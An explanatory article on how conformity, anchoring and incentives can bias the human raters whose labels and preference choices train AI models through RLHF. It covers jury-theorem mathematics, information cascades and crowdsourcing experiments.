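# Social influence and anchoring among the human raters who label AI training data

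## How human judgements become training data

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge material such as forum posts and chatbot answers. A worker might mark a post as hateful or harmless, or pick the better of two answers. These workers are usually called annotators, labellers, crowdworkers or raters. A label is the judgement a rater records on one item, or the single judgement a developer gets by combining several. Developers train models on labels and test models against them. Some labels are about plain facts, such as whether a photo contains a bicycle. Moral labels are about whether something is harmful, acceptable, offensive or right, and informed people may disagree about them.

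Judgements of either sort can be influenced by things unrelated to the item being judged. In experiments from the 1950s, people gave plainly wrong answers after everyone else in the room had done so. In experiments from the 1970s, people's estimates shifted towards the number on which a spun wheel had stopped. Raters could be influenced in similar ways, because some see a colleague's answer or a label proposed by a model, and nearly all are paid to follow someone else's instructions.

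### One moral question, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "My grandmother has dementia and keeps asking when her husband will be home. He died years ago. Can I tell her he's out shopping?" The developer has a model write two responses. Response A says the white lie is kind and offers some wording for it. Response B advises against lying and suggests inviting her to talk about him. Five raters read both responses, and three pick A and two pick B.

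A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers like this format because qualities such as harmlessness and tone are hard to pin down in a single correct response, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that "preferred" means only better than the other response on the screen, so both responses may be bad. The record usually also omits how strong the preference was. In early work, the AI company Anthropic gave raters an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but reduced each answer to a plain choice before training, so the training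 data did not distinguish hesitant raters from certain ones.

The developer may keep all five choices or reduce them to one. Under a majority vote, the dataset records only that A was preferred and omits the two votes for B.

Developers next train a reward model, which scores responses. They often make one by taking a language model and replacing its final output layer with one that returns a single number. They train it on many thousands of preference pairs until it tends to give the preferred response the higher score. In the last step, the main model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Liu and colleagues describe a penalty that keeps the main model close to its starting point, because otherwise training may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement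 learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters prefer responses like A across many similar pairs, the finished model will tend to recommend the white lie to its users.

Moral preference pairs can also come from settings other than chatbots. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a design in which raters compare two recorded drives by an autonomous vehicle and choose the more ethically appropriate one, and a reward model learns from their choices. Companies disclose little about their own pipelines. AI systems now supply some of the preferences, and Lambert writes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

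### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models rest on a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 0.41 in favour of A gives 60%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

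The training program adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by computing $-\log P$ of the rater's choice for each pair and reducing the average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to reward differences. If the grandmother pair were the only data, its five separate choices, three for A and two against, would fit best with a score gap of $\ln(3/2)$, about 0.41. If those choices were replaced by a single majority label for A, a larger gap would always fit better.

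The formula assumes that each response has one score, which is the same for every rater. It therefore treats the two choices of B as random noise, even if those raters chose B on principle. The fitting step also multiplies the probabilities of all the choices together (by summing their logarithms), which is correct only if the choices are independent of one another. The standard formula has no term for who the rater was or what the rater had just seen.

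Real raters break these assumptions in known ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two. First, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. Second, raters differ from one another, and if there are several types of rater, the developer cannot work out the mix from pairwise choices and would need rankings of three or more responses. Lambert adds that a rater's preferences may shift over a long run of items, while the reward model treats every item as independent. The data also don't show whether one rater's choice depended on another's. The five records would be the same if the second and third raters had chosen A because they saw the first rater choose it.

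### How developers check and combine labels

Majority vote keeps the answer that the most raters gave. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), it is a strong baseline compared with more complex methods, but it assumes all raters are equally reliable and err at random, and it can discard valid minority views.

In manual adjudication, a person reviews each item that raters disagreed on and decides its label. This is slow and expensive, but it can break ties and correct mistakes.

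Inter-rater agreement measures how often raters give the same label, usually with a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two raters agree on 80% of posts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.6.

*The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) reports that language projects commonly admit only workers who pass an initial quiz or do well on gold items. These are test items with a fixed expected answer, mixed into the ordinary work.

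A consensus procedure is any step that turns differing labels into one or pushes raters to agree. Examples include majority vote, adjudication, discussion among raters, and dropping raters who agree too little with the rest. Gold items can have the same effect when the expected answer is a matter of opinion.

### Anchoring and conformity

Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards a value or answer seen beforehand. The classic demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, so participants had every reason to know that the number was unrelated to the United Nations. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and asked for an estimate. Participants who had seen 10 gave a median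 estimate of 25, and those who had seen 65 gave a median of 45. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Conformity means shifting one's judgement towards what other people have answered, or what one believes they have answered. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated one real participant among six to eight confederates and asked each person in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. In 12 of 18 rounds, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. Without this pressure, people make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 participants sided with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices, although about a quarter of them never did. One confederate answering wrongly had little effect, two raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, and larger majorities added little. A single truthful partner cut the errors to a quarter. The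 participants were male American college students, and many later replications also used American students, according to *The power of social influence*, a more recent repeat of the experiment.

Asch interviewed the participants afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others went along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results. The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard named these two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, and researchers still use their terms. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, to gain approval or avoid rejection. For a paid rater, rejection can mean that the client refuses the work.

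Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task with changes meant to raise or lower normative influence. Each participant faced 24 false majorities. Participants sitting face to face followed the majority 7.08 times on average. Those behind partitions, who pressed buttons and saw the supposed answers of the others as lights, followed it 5.92 times. The average rose to 12.47 when the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, and fell to 1.37 when participants behind partitions first wrote down their own judgement. The groups were small, with 11 to 15 people, and some participants did not understand that their answers were anonymous. Still, a rater alone at a screen is closer to the partitioned setting than to Asch's classroom, and the partitions alone removed only a small part of the effect.

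### Where influence can enter the work of rating

Influence has five ways into a pipeline like the one above.

- Other raters' answers reach a rater through group discussion, through a displayed tally, or through an adjudication screen that lists the earlier votes.
- A model suggestion is a label that an AI system proposes before or while the rater decides. Eckman and colleagues describe the trade-off: suggestions speed up the work, but raters may trust them too much and leave errors standing.
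- Instructions define the categories and often give examples, on which raters sometimes lean too heavily. A guideline to mark down any response that recommends deception would settle the grandmother pair before anyone had read it.
- Time limits favour shortcuts. Survey researchers use the word satisficing for what people do when they take the first reasonable answer instead of thinking a question through.
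- Pay may depend on passing gold items or on agreeing with other raters. A rater who fears losing the money has a reason to guess the expected answer, even without seeing anyone else's.

Some of this influence is deliberate. Developers write instructions to influence how raters label, and a rater who follows them is doing the job. The other four sources of influence exist mostly to save time or money or to control quality, and any effect they have on a moral judgement is a side effect.

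### Why moral labels are the harder case

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements made under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, on which two reasonable raters may differ. They are therefore not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. Survey research gives a reason to expect moral judgements to be especially easy to influence. In Eckman and colleagues' account, a person answering a question has to understand it, search memory for something relevant, use that to form an answer and fit the answer to the options available. People often have no ready-made opinion to recall, so they form one when asked, and the wording, the response options and the previous question can all shape it. A rater who has never thought about lying to people with dementia, for example, forms a view on the spot, and whatever else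 is on the screen may influence it.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for treating a rater's choice as a measurement of a preference. Raters must share an understanding of what they are judging, their views must be stable over time, and the task must not distort those views. A comparison between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one plausibly meets all three conditions. Judgements about harmfulness or appropriateness meet them less often, because raters interpret the criteria differently and may have no settled view.

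The grandmother question also has no known right answer. Asch could count how often people yielded because he knew which line was correct, and a developer who doubts a label about a bicycle can look at the photo again. If seeing one another's answers moved the raters' vote on the grandmother question from 3–2 for A to 4–1 for B, the label would change, but the developer could not tell from the item whether it had become better or worse. A gold item would not help, because its expected answer would be the developer's own opinion. High agreement would not help either, because raters who copy each other also agree.

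Researchers can detect a shift in judgement without knowing the correct answer. In their wheel of fortune experiment, Tversky and Kahneman compared the estimates of groups that had seen different numbers, which did not require knowing the true share of African countries in the United Nations. For moral items, researchers can likewise show something to a random half of the raters, hide it from the rest and compare the labels. A difference shows that the judgements shifted, but not why. A rater may have given in to the majority, or may have learned something true about dementia care from a colleague and changed their mind. Asch had this doubt about earlier experiments in which students revised their stated preferences after hearing what a majority or an authority thought. He asked whether the students had really changed their opinions or had only given the answers they thought good subjects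 should give.

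## What theory predicts when raters are not independent

Developers who collect five labels for one item expect the raters' mistakes to cancel out. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter is more likely than not to be right, and each votes independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision, and a very large group is almost certain to.

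Independent raters may still agree often, because they all see the same post and it may be plainly hateful. The theorem only requires their errors to be independent, meaning that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

### The effective number of raters

Suppose $n$ raters each score how harmful a post is, and each score differs from the correct one by a random error. The errors are zero on average and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of how widely they spread. Any two raters' errors have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always identical. The average of the $n$ scores then has variance

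$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

The first term in the left-hand bracket comes from the raters' individual errors. The second comes from the $n(n-1)$ ways of pairing one rater with another, each of which contributes $\rho\sigma^2$. An average of $m$ independent raters would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of raters:

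$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the errors of $n$ raters have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the raters are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, five raters are equivalent to about 2.3 independent raters, and a hundred are equivalent to about 3.3. Adding raters can never raise this number above $1/\rho$, which here is also 3.3 after rounding. Clemen and Winkler (1985) described the general principle that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. The formula is exact for averaged scores when every pair of raters has the same correlation, but it is only a guide for majority votes.

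Raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters never see one another's answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the formula to raters who share an employer, a region and working conditions. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an illustration, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

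Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish correlated errors from a shared shift in preference. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a soothing response. The overall preference for such responses rises by 3 points, whether or not the raters' errors are correlated. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would only measure the shifted preference more precisely.

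In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

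Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random from the annotators' answers and estimated their effective number at 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset. Random draws can reflect how hard an item is, but not whether raters influenced each other. The effective number of raters who work separately may therefore be only about half their actual number, simply because the same items mislead many of them.

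### Why agreement can rise as accuracy falls

If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time (30.9% with exactly three right, 36.0% with exactly four and 16.8% with all five). If the other four copy the first rater on half the items, the majority is right on those items only when the first rater is, which is 70% of the time. Overall accuracy then falls to 76.8%, the midpoint of 83.7% and 70%.

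Two independent raters agree 58% of the time, because both are right on 49% of items and both are wrong on 9%. Raters always agree on the copied items, which raises their overall agreement to 79%.

| | All items independent | Half the items copied |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| Two raters agree | 58% | 79% |
| Cohen's kappa, if both labels are equally common | 0.16 | 0.58 |
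| Effective number of raters | 5 | 1.7 |

A developer who chose whichever of these two ways of working produced more agreement would choose the less accurate one. Correcting for chance wouldn't prevent this mistake, because kappa rises too. Checking each rater's accuracy separately wouldn't prevent it either, because each is still right 70% of the time.

Occasional copying does less harm in a large group. Suppose each rater separately copies the same leader on some fraction $q$ of items. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right with probability $0.7(1-q)$. This is above one half when $q$ is below about 29%, so a large enough group will outvote the leader. Above that level, a large group is right only when the leader is right. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that the jury theorem can fail when an opinion leader is reliable, which is paradoxical because people have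 good reason to follow reliable leaders.

### How an information cascade forms

Raters may copy one another even when they think carefully and have no wish to please anyone. Two economics papers showed this: *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). An information cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information.

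Suppose raters take turns labeling a post as harmful or acceptable. Each sees the earlier labels but not the reasons for them. Before anyone reads the post, the two labels are equally likely to be correct, and each rater forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time.

1. The first rater follows their own impression, so the label reveals it.
2. If the second rater's impression matches the first label, they repeat it. If it conflicts, the two impressions cancel out and the second rater tosses a coin.
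3. Suppose the first two labels are both "harmful" and the third rater's impression is "acceptable". The first label reveals an impression of harm, and the second probably does too. Weighing all three by Bayes' rule gives a 57% chance that the post is harmful, so the third rater also answers "harmful".
4. The fourth rater knows that the third would have answered "harmful" with either impression. The third label therefore adds nothing, and the fourth rater faces the same choice as the third did. So does everyone afterwards.

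If the first two labels differ, they cancel out and the third rater is in the first rater's position. Sooner or later two labels in a row will match in a way that starts a cascade. When private impressions are right with probability $p$, the chance that a long line of raters settles on the correct label is

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

For $p=0.7$, the chance of settling on the correct label is 75.3%. A line of a thousand raters would settle on the wrong label about one time in four, whereas the majority of five raters working separately would be wrong about one time in six.

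Banerjee gives an extreme case. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and A is known to have a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine people have private information that favours B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first's, which leaves A's slight initial advantage, so the second person also chooses A. The third person learns nothing from that choice, and all hundred end up at A. If the second person had ignored the first and gone to B, the third would have followed, and so would everyone else.

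Joining the herd is sensible for each person but deprives later people of information. Banerjee shows that a large group can do better if the first several people choose without seeing anyone else's choice. In their 2021 survey of this research, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues mention a related precaution: judges in the ancient Sanhedrin voted from most junior to most senior, as those in US Navy courts still do. In their model, a first person with only slightly better information than the rest can start a cascade at once.

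Cascades are also easy to break. Because a cascade is based on little evidence, a single new piece of public information can change everyone's behaviour. An overconfident rater can also help break one, because a second rater who never defers gives the third rater real information.

The model applies to tasks that show raters earlier votes, such as an adjudication screen that lists them or a display with a running tally, but not to tasks where raters can't see one another's answers. Even when the votes are visible, real raters may give them more or less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes.

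### When raters are rewarded for agreeing

Raters who don't see each other's work can still converge if agreement is rewarded. Developers often lack trusted answers, so they estimate each rater's reliability from the labels alone. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, describe a well-known method by Dawid and Skene that estimates the correct labels and each rater's pattern of errors together. Raters who usually match the estimated answers get more weight. On one language dataset with five labels per item, the method was right on 89.9% of items and majority vote on 84.5%. But if raters make the same mistakes, those mistakes can raise their estimated reliability. With Kohli's nine AI judges, the method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than majority vote.

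Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, used game theory to ask how workers would respond if employers used methods of this kind to judge who seemed competent enough to keep. In their model, some workers have real information about the correct label and others have none. All share a "prejudice", a cue that leads people to the same answer but is unrelated to the truth. In a translation task, for instance, people may assume that a foreign word means the same as a similar-sounding word in their own language. A bilingual worker may know better, but if everyone else gives the similar-sounding word, the correct translation will look like a mistake.

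The workers answer at the same time, without seeing one another's answers. The game has three equilibria, meaning situations in which no worker can gain by changing their behaviour alone:

- Everyone answers at random. This is unstable, because two workers who coordinate can draw in the rest.
- Informed workers answer honestly and the others answer at random. This is what the developer wants.
- Everyone reports the prejudice, including the workers who know the right answer.

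Della Penna and Reid then prove that no method in this class can rule out the third outcome. Two crowds could submit identical labels even if everyone in the first is informed and honest and everyone in the second is reporting the prejudice. A method that uses only the labels has to treat the crowds alike, so it either accepts the second or rejects the first. A small set of trusted answers solves the problem by exposing some of the workers who report the prejudice. The developer can then judge other workers by comparing their labels on shared items with those of workers already checked.

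Raters have this incentive when a project drops or underpays those who disagree with the rest, but not when pay is fixed and the developer uses agreement only to combine labels afterwards. The theorem also assumes that there are no trusted answers, but many projects include gold items, which supply such answers for factual labels. On moral questions, gold items only reward raters for predicting the developer's opinion.

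Raters could share a cue, such as an expectation that other raters will mark any post with a swear word as offensive. The formal model captures this only loosely. In it, each worker draws the prejudice separately from a common distribution, so workers agree often only if one answer dominates that distribution. A swear-word rule would instead lead all raters to label posts with a swear word "offensive" and posts without one "acceptable". The proof also assumes a method that uses only the submitted labels. A developer who knew what share of the posts was really harmful could notice that the labels came out in the wrong proportions, though few developers would know that share.

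The theorem shows that the bad equilibrium exists, but not that raters would reach it. Della Penna and Reid called for experiments to test whether they would. They conjectured that if there are equal numbers of informed and uninformed workers, the crowd is more likely to settle on whichever set of answers is more predictable. If they are right, moral labels would be at particular risk, because honest opinions vary and the conventional answer is often easy to guess.

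### Models in which influence helps

Influence can do good in a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person starts with a numerical estimate. In every round, they replace it with an average of their own and other people's estimates, weighted by how much they trust each person. If links of trust connect everyone and people keep some weight on their own view, all the estimates converge on a single number.

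The number the raters converge on is a weighted average of their starting estimates, where $w_i$ is the weight of person $i$'s estimate and the weights add up to 1. If the starting errors are independent and equally large, this final number is worth $1/\sum w_i^2$ independent raters. Five raters with equal influence are worth five independent raters, but if one has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, they are worth only 2.5. The five end up in perfect agreement in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart from the agreement alone.

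If all raters have equal influence, the group's average stays the same, although the typical rater becomes more accurate by moving towards it. The average improves only if the raters who are furthest off move more than the rest. Suppose five raters estimate the number of people in a photo that shows 50, and they guess 40, 45, 50, 55 and 100. The average is 58. If the last rater sees the other guesses and comes down to 60 while the others stay put, the average becomes 50. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, list this as one reason why influence can help, and cite experiments in which it did. They also cite cases in which it hurt, including some where one person had too much influence.

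These benefits depend on several conditions. People's initial answers must scatter around the truth, because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. Influence must be spread widely or go mainly to the more accurate people. The answer format must also let people adjust their answers by small amounts.

The last condition also matters for cascades. Banerjee describes a variant in which each person privately receives a number drawn from a bell curve centered on the truth, then announces their best numerical guess. Later people can work out exactly what earlier ones knew, so the guesses converge on the truth. A choice between "harmful" and "acceptable" hides much more about the strength of a rater's evidence than a slider from 0 to 100 would. A scale with only a few points still allows wrong cascades, and Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their survey that adding more options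 doesn't always reduce the resulting errors.

### When a moral question has no agreed answer

All these results assume there is a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. If the grandmother question has no right answer, a rater cannot be wrong about it, so "error correlation" and "accuracy" have no meaning.

Someone who believes that moral questions have right answers can still apply the mathematics, but must also assume that raters are right more often than not, which nobody can check. If five independent raters were each right only 40% of the time, their majority would be right 31.7% of the time, and a larger group would do worse. If the other raters copied the first on half the items, the majority's accuracy would rise to 35.9%.

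A developer could instead aim to learn what a population thinks. The effective-number formula still applies, with each rater's answer treated as a sample of public opinion. Suppose the population splits 60 to 40 on each of many questions, and five randomly chosen people answer each one. If they answer independently, all five will agree on 9% of the questions. If four of them copy the first on half the questions, all five will agree on 54%, and these divisive questions will look settled even though no one has made a moral mistake.

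A developer might also collect moral labels to give people a say in how a model behaves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Jury Theorems* explains, jury theorems are about whether a decision meets an external standard, not whether it respects people's right to take part. For this purpose, it matters whether a rater changed their label because of a good argument or to protect their pay, since only the first rater has expressed a view. The effective-number formula treats the two the same if both end up matching the majority.

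## Experiments in which raters see other people's answers

Most experiments on whether raters copy one another have used questions with known answers, so researchers can report both whether the labels changed and whether they became more accurate. The results conflict. In the study closest to paid labelling, workers became less accurate when they saw a count of earlier votes, while in other studies people became more accurate when they first answered alone and then talked to each other.

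### Vote counts shown to paid workers

For *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Workers who saw no earlier votes matched existing judgments by experts at NIST, the US standards agency, about 80% of the time.

In one test, Eickhoff showed workers an invented count of how many of ten previous users had found a document relevant. As the count rose from 0 to 10, workers became steadily more likely to answer "relevant", whether or not the document was. Counts of 4 to 6 had little effect, and low counts influenced answers slightly less than high ones.

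A second test showed workers the real earlier votes, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. The main experiment used 4,500 pairs of topic and document, with three workers per pair at three cents a label. It also covered other quirks of task design:

| What workers saw | Labels that matched the experts |
|---|---|
| The document alone | 79% |
| The document and the real count of earlier votes | 69% |
| The document and three uninformative details, with about half of the details marked "unknown" | 70% |
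| The uninformative details first, and the document only after a provisional answer | 63% |
| Three documents to rank, one of them a worse version of another | 71% |

Showing votes lowered accuracy more on some sets than on others. Accuracy fell from 82% to 60% on one year's set of news articles, but only from 81% to 78% on the previous year's. The drop was statistically significant in six of the nine sets.

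Eickhoff attributes the lower accuracy to later workers following early mistakes. That can't fully explain it, because copying equally accurate colleagues doesn't lower a worker's own accuracy. Workers may also have read less carefully once they could rely on the vote count. If so, showing the count does more harm than the copying models predict, because it reduces individual accuracy as well as independence.

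The errors also affected trained models. Eickhoff used the labels to train systems that rank search results, and scored their rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. On news articles, one system scored 0.38 when trained on labels from experts, 0.32 on labels from workers who saw only the document, and 0.28 on labels from workers who saw the votes. A standard formula that needs no training scored 0.25.

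In an experiment by Burghardt and colleagues that more closely resembles preference labeling, about 1,170 Mechanical Turk workers chose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. Without any label, they chose the answer at the top of the screen 52% of the time. When that answer was labeled the most popular, they chose it 59% of the time, although the researchers had picked it at random. The workers had no financial reason to be accurate, so careful raters might be influenced less. A shift of seven percentage points could still decide many close pairs. In the researchers' simulations, when two answers were similar in quality, an early lead in popularity could keep the worse one ranked first.

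A developer can avoid this problem by hiding the votes. Draws and colleagues' checklist for people who commission crowd work appears in Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues' *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021). One of the checklist's twelve questions is whether the task gives workers any idea of how other people judged the item.

### Votes on a website and "popular" words

The largest experiment on visible votes took place on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the results of giving some comments a random initial up-vote and others a random initial down-vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A random up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. A random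 down-vote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some users added more down-votes while others up-voted the comment to defend it, and the two responses cancelled out.

Votes can change because people change their minds or because different people vote. The researchers followed the same users over time to separate these causes. The false votes attracted more voters, but Taylor reports little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. The share of up-votes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change in how people voted.

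News-site users are a poor stand-in for paid raters in two ways. They choose what to vote on and can abstain, whereas a rater usually has to label whatever comes next, so the extra turnout wouldn't occur in rating work. The correction of false down-votes also depended on volunteers who cared enough about a score to fix it. A rater gains nothing from doing so, and Eickhoff's workers did follow low counts. The finding that one arbitrary early vote can influence many later ones if people can see it does carry over to raters.

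Visible popularity seems to influence people's taste most when quality is middling. Burghardt and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Salganik and others in which listeners could see how popular songs were. The best songs tended to become popular and the worst unpopular, but those in between could end up at any level of popularity. If labels behave the same way, showing raters a count of other people's answers will have little effect on how they label plainly hateful posts and much more on how they label borderline ones.

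Raters can also influence one another through words. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to describe a photograph of a smiling bartender, firefighter or police officer. The twelve photographs showed Black and white men and women in each job. Half of the tasks also displayed three "popular tags": "smile", "strong" and "clever". The analysis covered 1,260 descriptions by white workers whose first language was English.

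People tend to describe someone who fits their expectations in general, interpretive terms ("professional") and someone who doesn't in concrete ones ("holding a hose"), and Otterbacher looked for this habit among the workers. Without tags, the only such difference was that workers used more subjective words about white bartenders than about Black ones. With tags, they also used more subjective words about men than about women among bartenders and firefighters. Each of these differences accounted for 2% to 6% of the variation in word choice. The tags were the same for every photograph, so workers who only copied them would have described everyone the same way.

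The evidence that tags increased stereotyping is weaker than it looks. Otterbacher analysed the two halves of the experiment separately, and an effect can be significant in one half but not in the other even when the halves do not differ significantly. Otterbacher also chose the tags, and no group saw the same words without the heading "popular tags". The words alone may therefore have caused the effect, whether or not workers believed other people had written them.

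### Estimates that people revise after seeing others'

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and seated them in separate cubicles in groups of twelve. The students estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and answered each question five times. The first estimate was always private. Before each later estimate, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or no new information, depending on the question. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other.

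When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates became more alike, but the error of the group's combined estimate hardly changed. These students also became more confident than students who hadn't seen anyone else's estimates. The group's range of guesses narrowed and the true value ended up nearer its edge, so an outsider who took the narrow range as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

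Yet the typical student in those groups did improve, as an identity in the paper implies. If $x_i$ is each person's estimate, $\bar{x}$ the average and $\theta$ the truth, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\theta)^2=(\bar{x}-\theta)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the average individual error. The right side is the error of the group's average plus the diversity of the estimates. Suppose two people guess 40 and 70 when the truth is 50. Their average is 55, and the identity reads 250 = 25 + 225. If both then move to 55, it reads 25 = 25 + 0. Each person is now closer to the truth, but their average is no better, and the disagreement that would have warned an observer is gone. (Lorenz and colleagues applied the identity to logarithms, because a few guesses were enormous.)

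Those enormous guesses also inflated the average that students saw. Across the whole experiment, the first guesses about murders had a median of 170 and an average of 838, while the true number was 198. Most guesses were too low, so the high average happened to pull people in the right direction, and the group error fell slightly. On a question where most people guessed too high, the same display could have increased the error.

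Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that social influence reliably made a group's average estimate more accurate only in a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of connections. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network in which some people had far more influence than others, or a control group whose members revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. In the centralised network, the result depended on whether the influential people happened to be accurate, as Becker (2018) explains in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*.

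Whether equal influence is best depends on how the first guesses are distributed. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. Groups with equal influence made smaller errors when first guesses followed a bell curve, but groups with unequal influence did better when a few guesses were extremely high. Those few guesses raise an equally weighted average, whereas a single influential person is unlikely to have made one of them.

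Both findings concern numerical estimates. A vote of "harmful" or "acceptable" can't be a thousand times too large, so the gain Almaatouq and colleagues found for unequal influence is no reason for a developer to show a senior rater's vote first.

The students estimating crime figures had little to go on except one another's guesses, so it was sensible for them to follow the group, while a rater has the post itself to read. Unlike raters, the students could not have their work rejected for disagreeing. The experiment therefore measures almost only informational influence.

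### Discussion and reasons

The results of Lorenz and colleagues surprised Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), who suspected that people needed reasons as well as numbers and replied in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 factual questions privately. Some then spent 90 seconds on each question in an online chat with a group of eight to ten, where they could see everyone's first estimate and confidence. Afterwards, each gave a second private estimate. Each of the three conditions had more than 90 students. One had no discussion. The other two did, with one paying for individual accuracy and the other for the accuracy of the group's median.

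Second estimates were significantly better than first ones on 12 of the 16 questions in both discussion conditions, and on none when students worked alone. Under the same rule for individual pay, the average accuracy bonus was $4.60 with discussion and $3.71 without. But the two experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because the researchers scored individual estimates, and the identity above shows that these can improve while the group's average stays the same.

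Discussion helped with some questions and not others. The median error on the Earth's circumference fell from about 20,500 miles to 7,100 in the condition with individual pay. Students did not improve in either discussion condition on the share of Americans who own a pet, the share who paid no income tax or the height of the tallest dog. One explanation is that a student who knows the circumference can convince the others, while nobody in the group knows the pet figure. The students' agreement would not show which questions discussion had helped with. Where the group's median determined pay, estimates drew significantly closer on 14 questions but improved on only 12, so on at least two questions the students converged without becoming more accurate.

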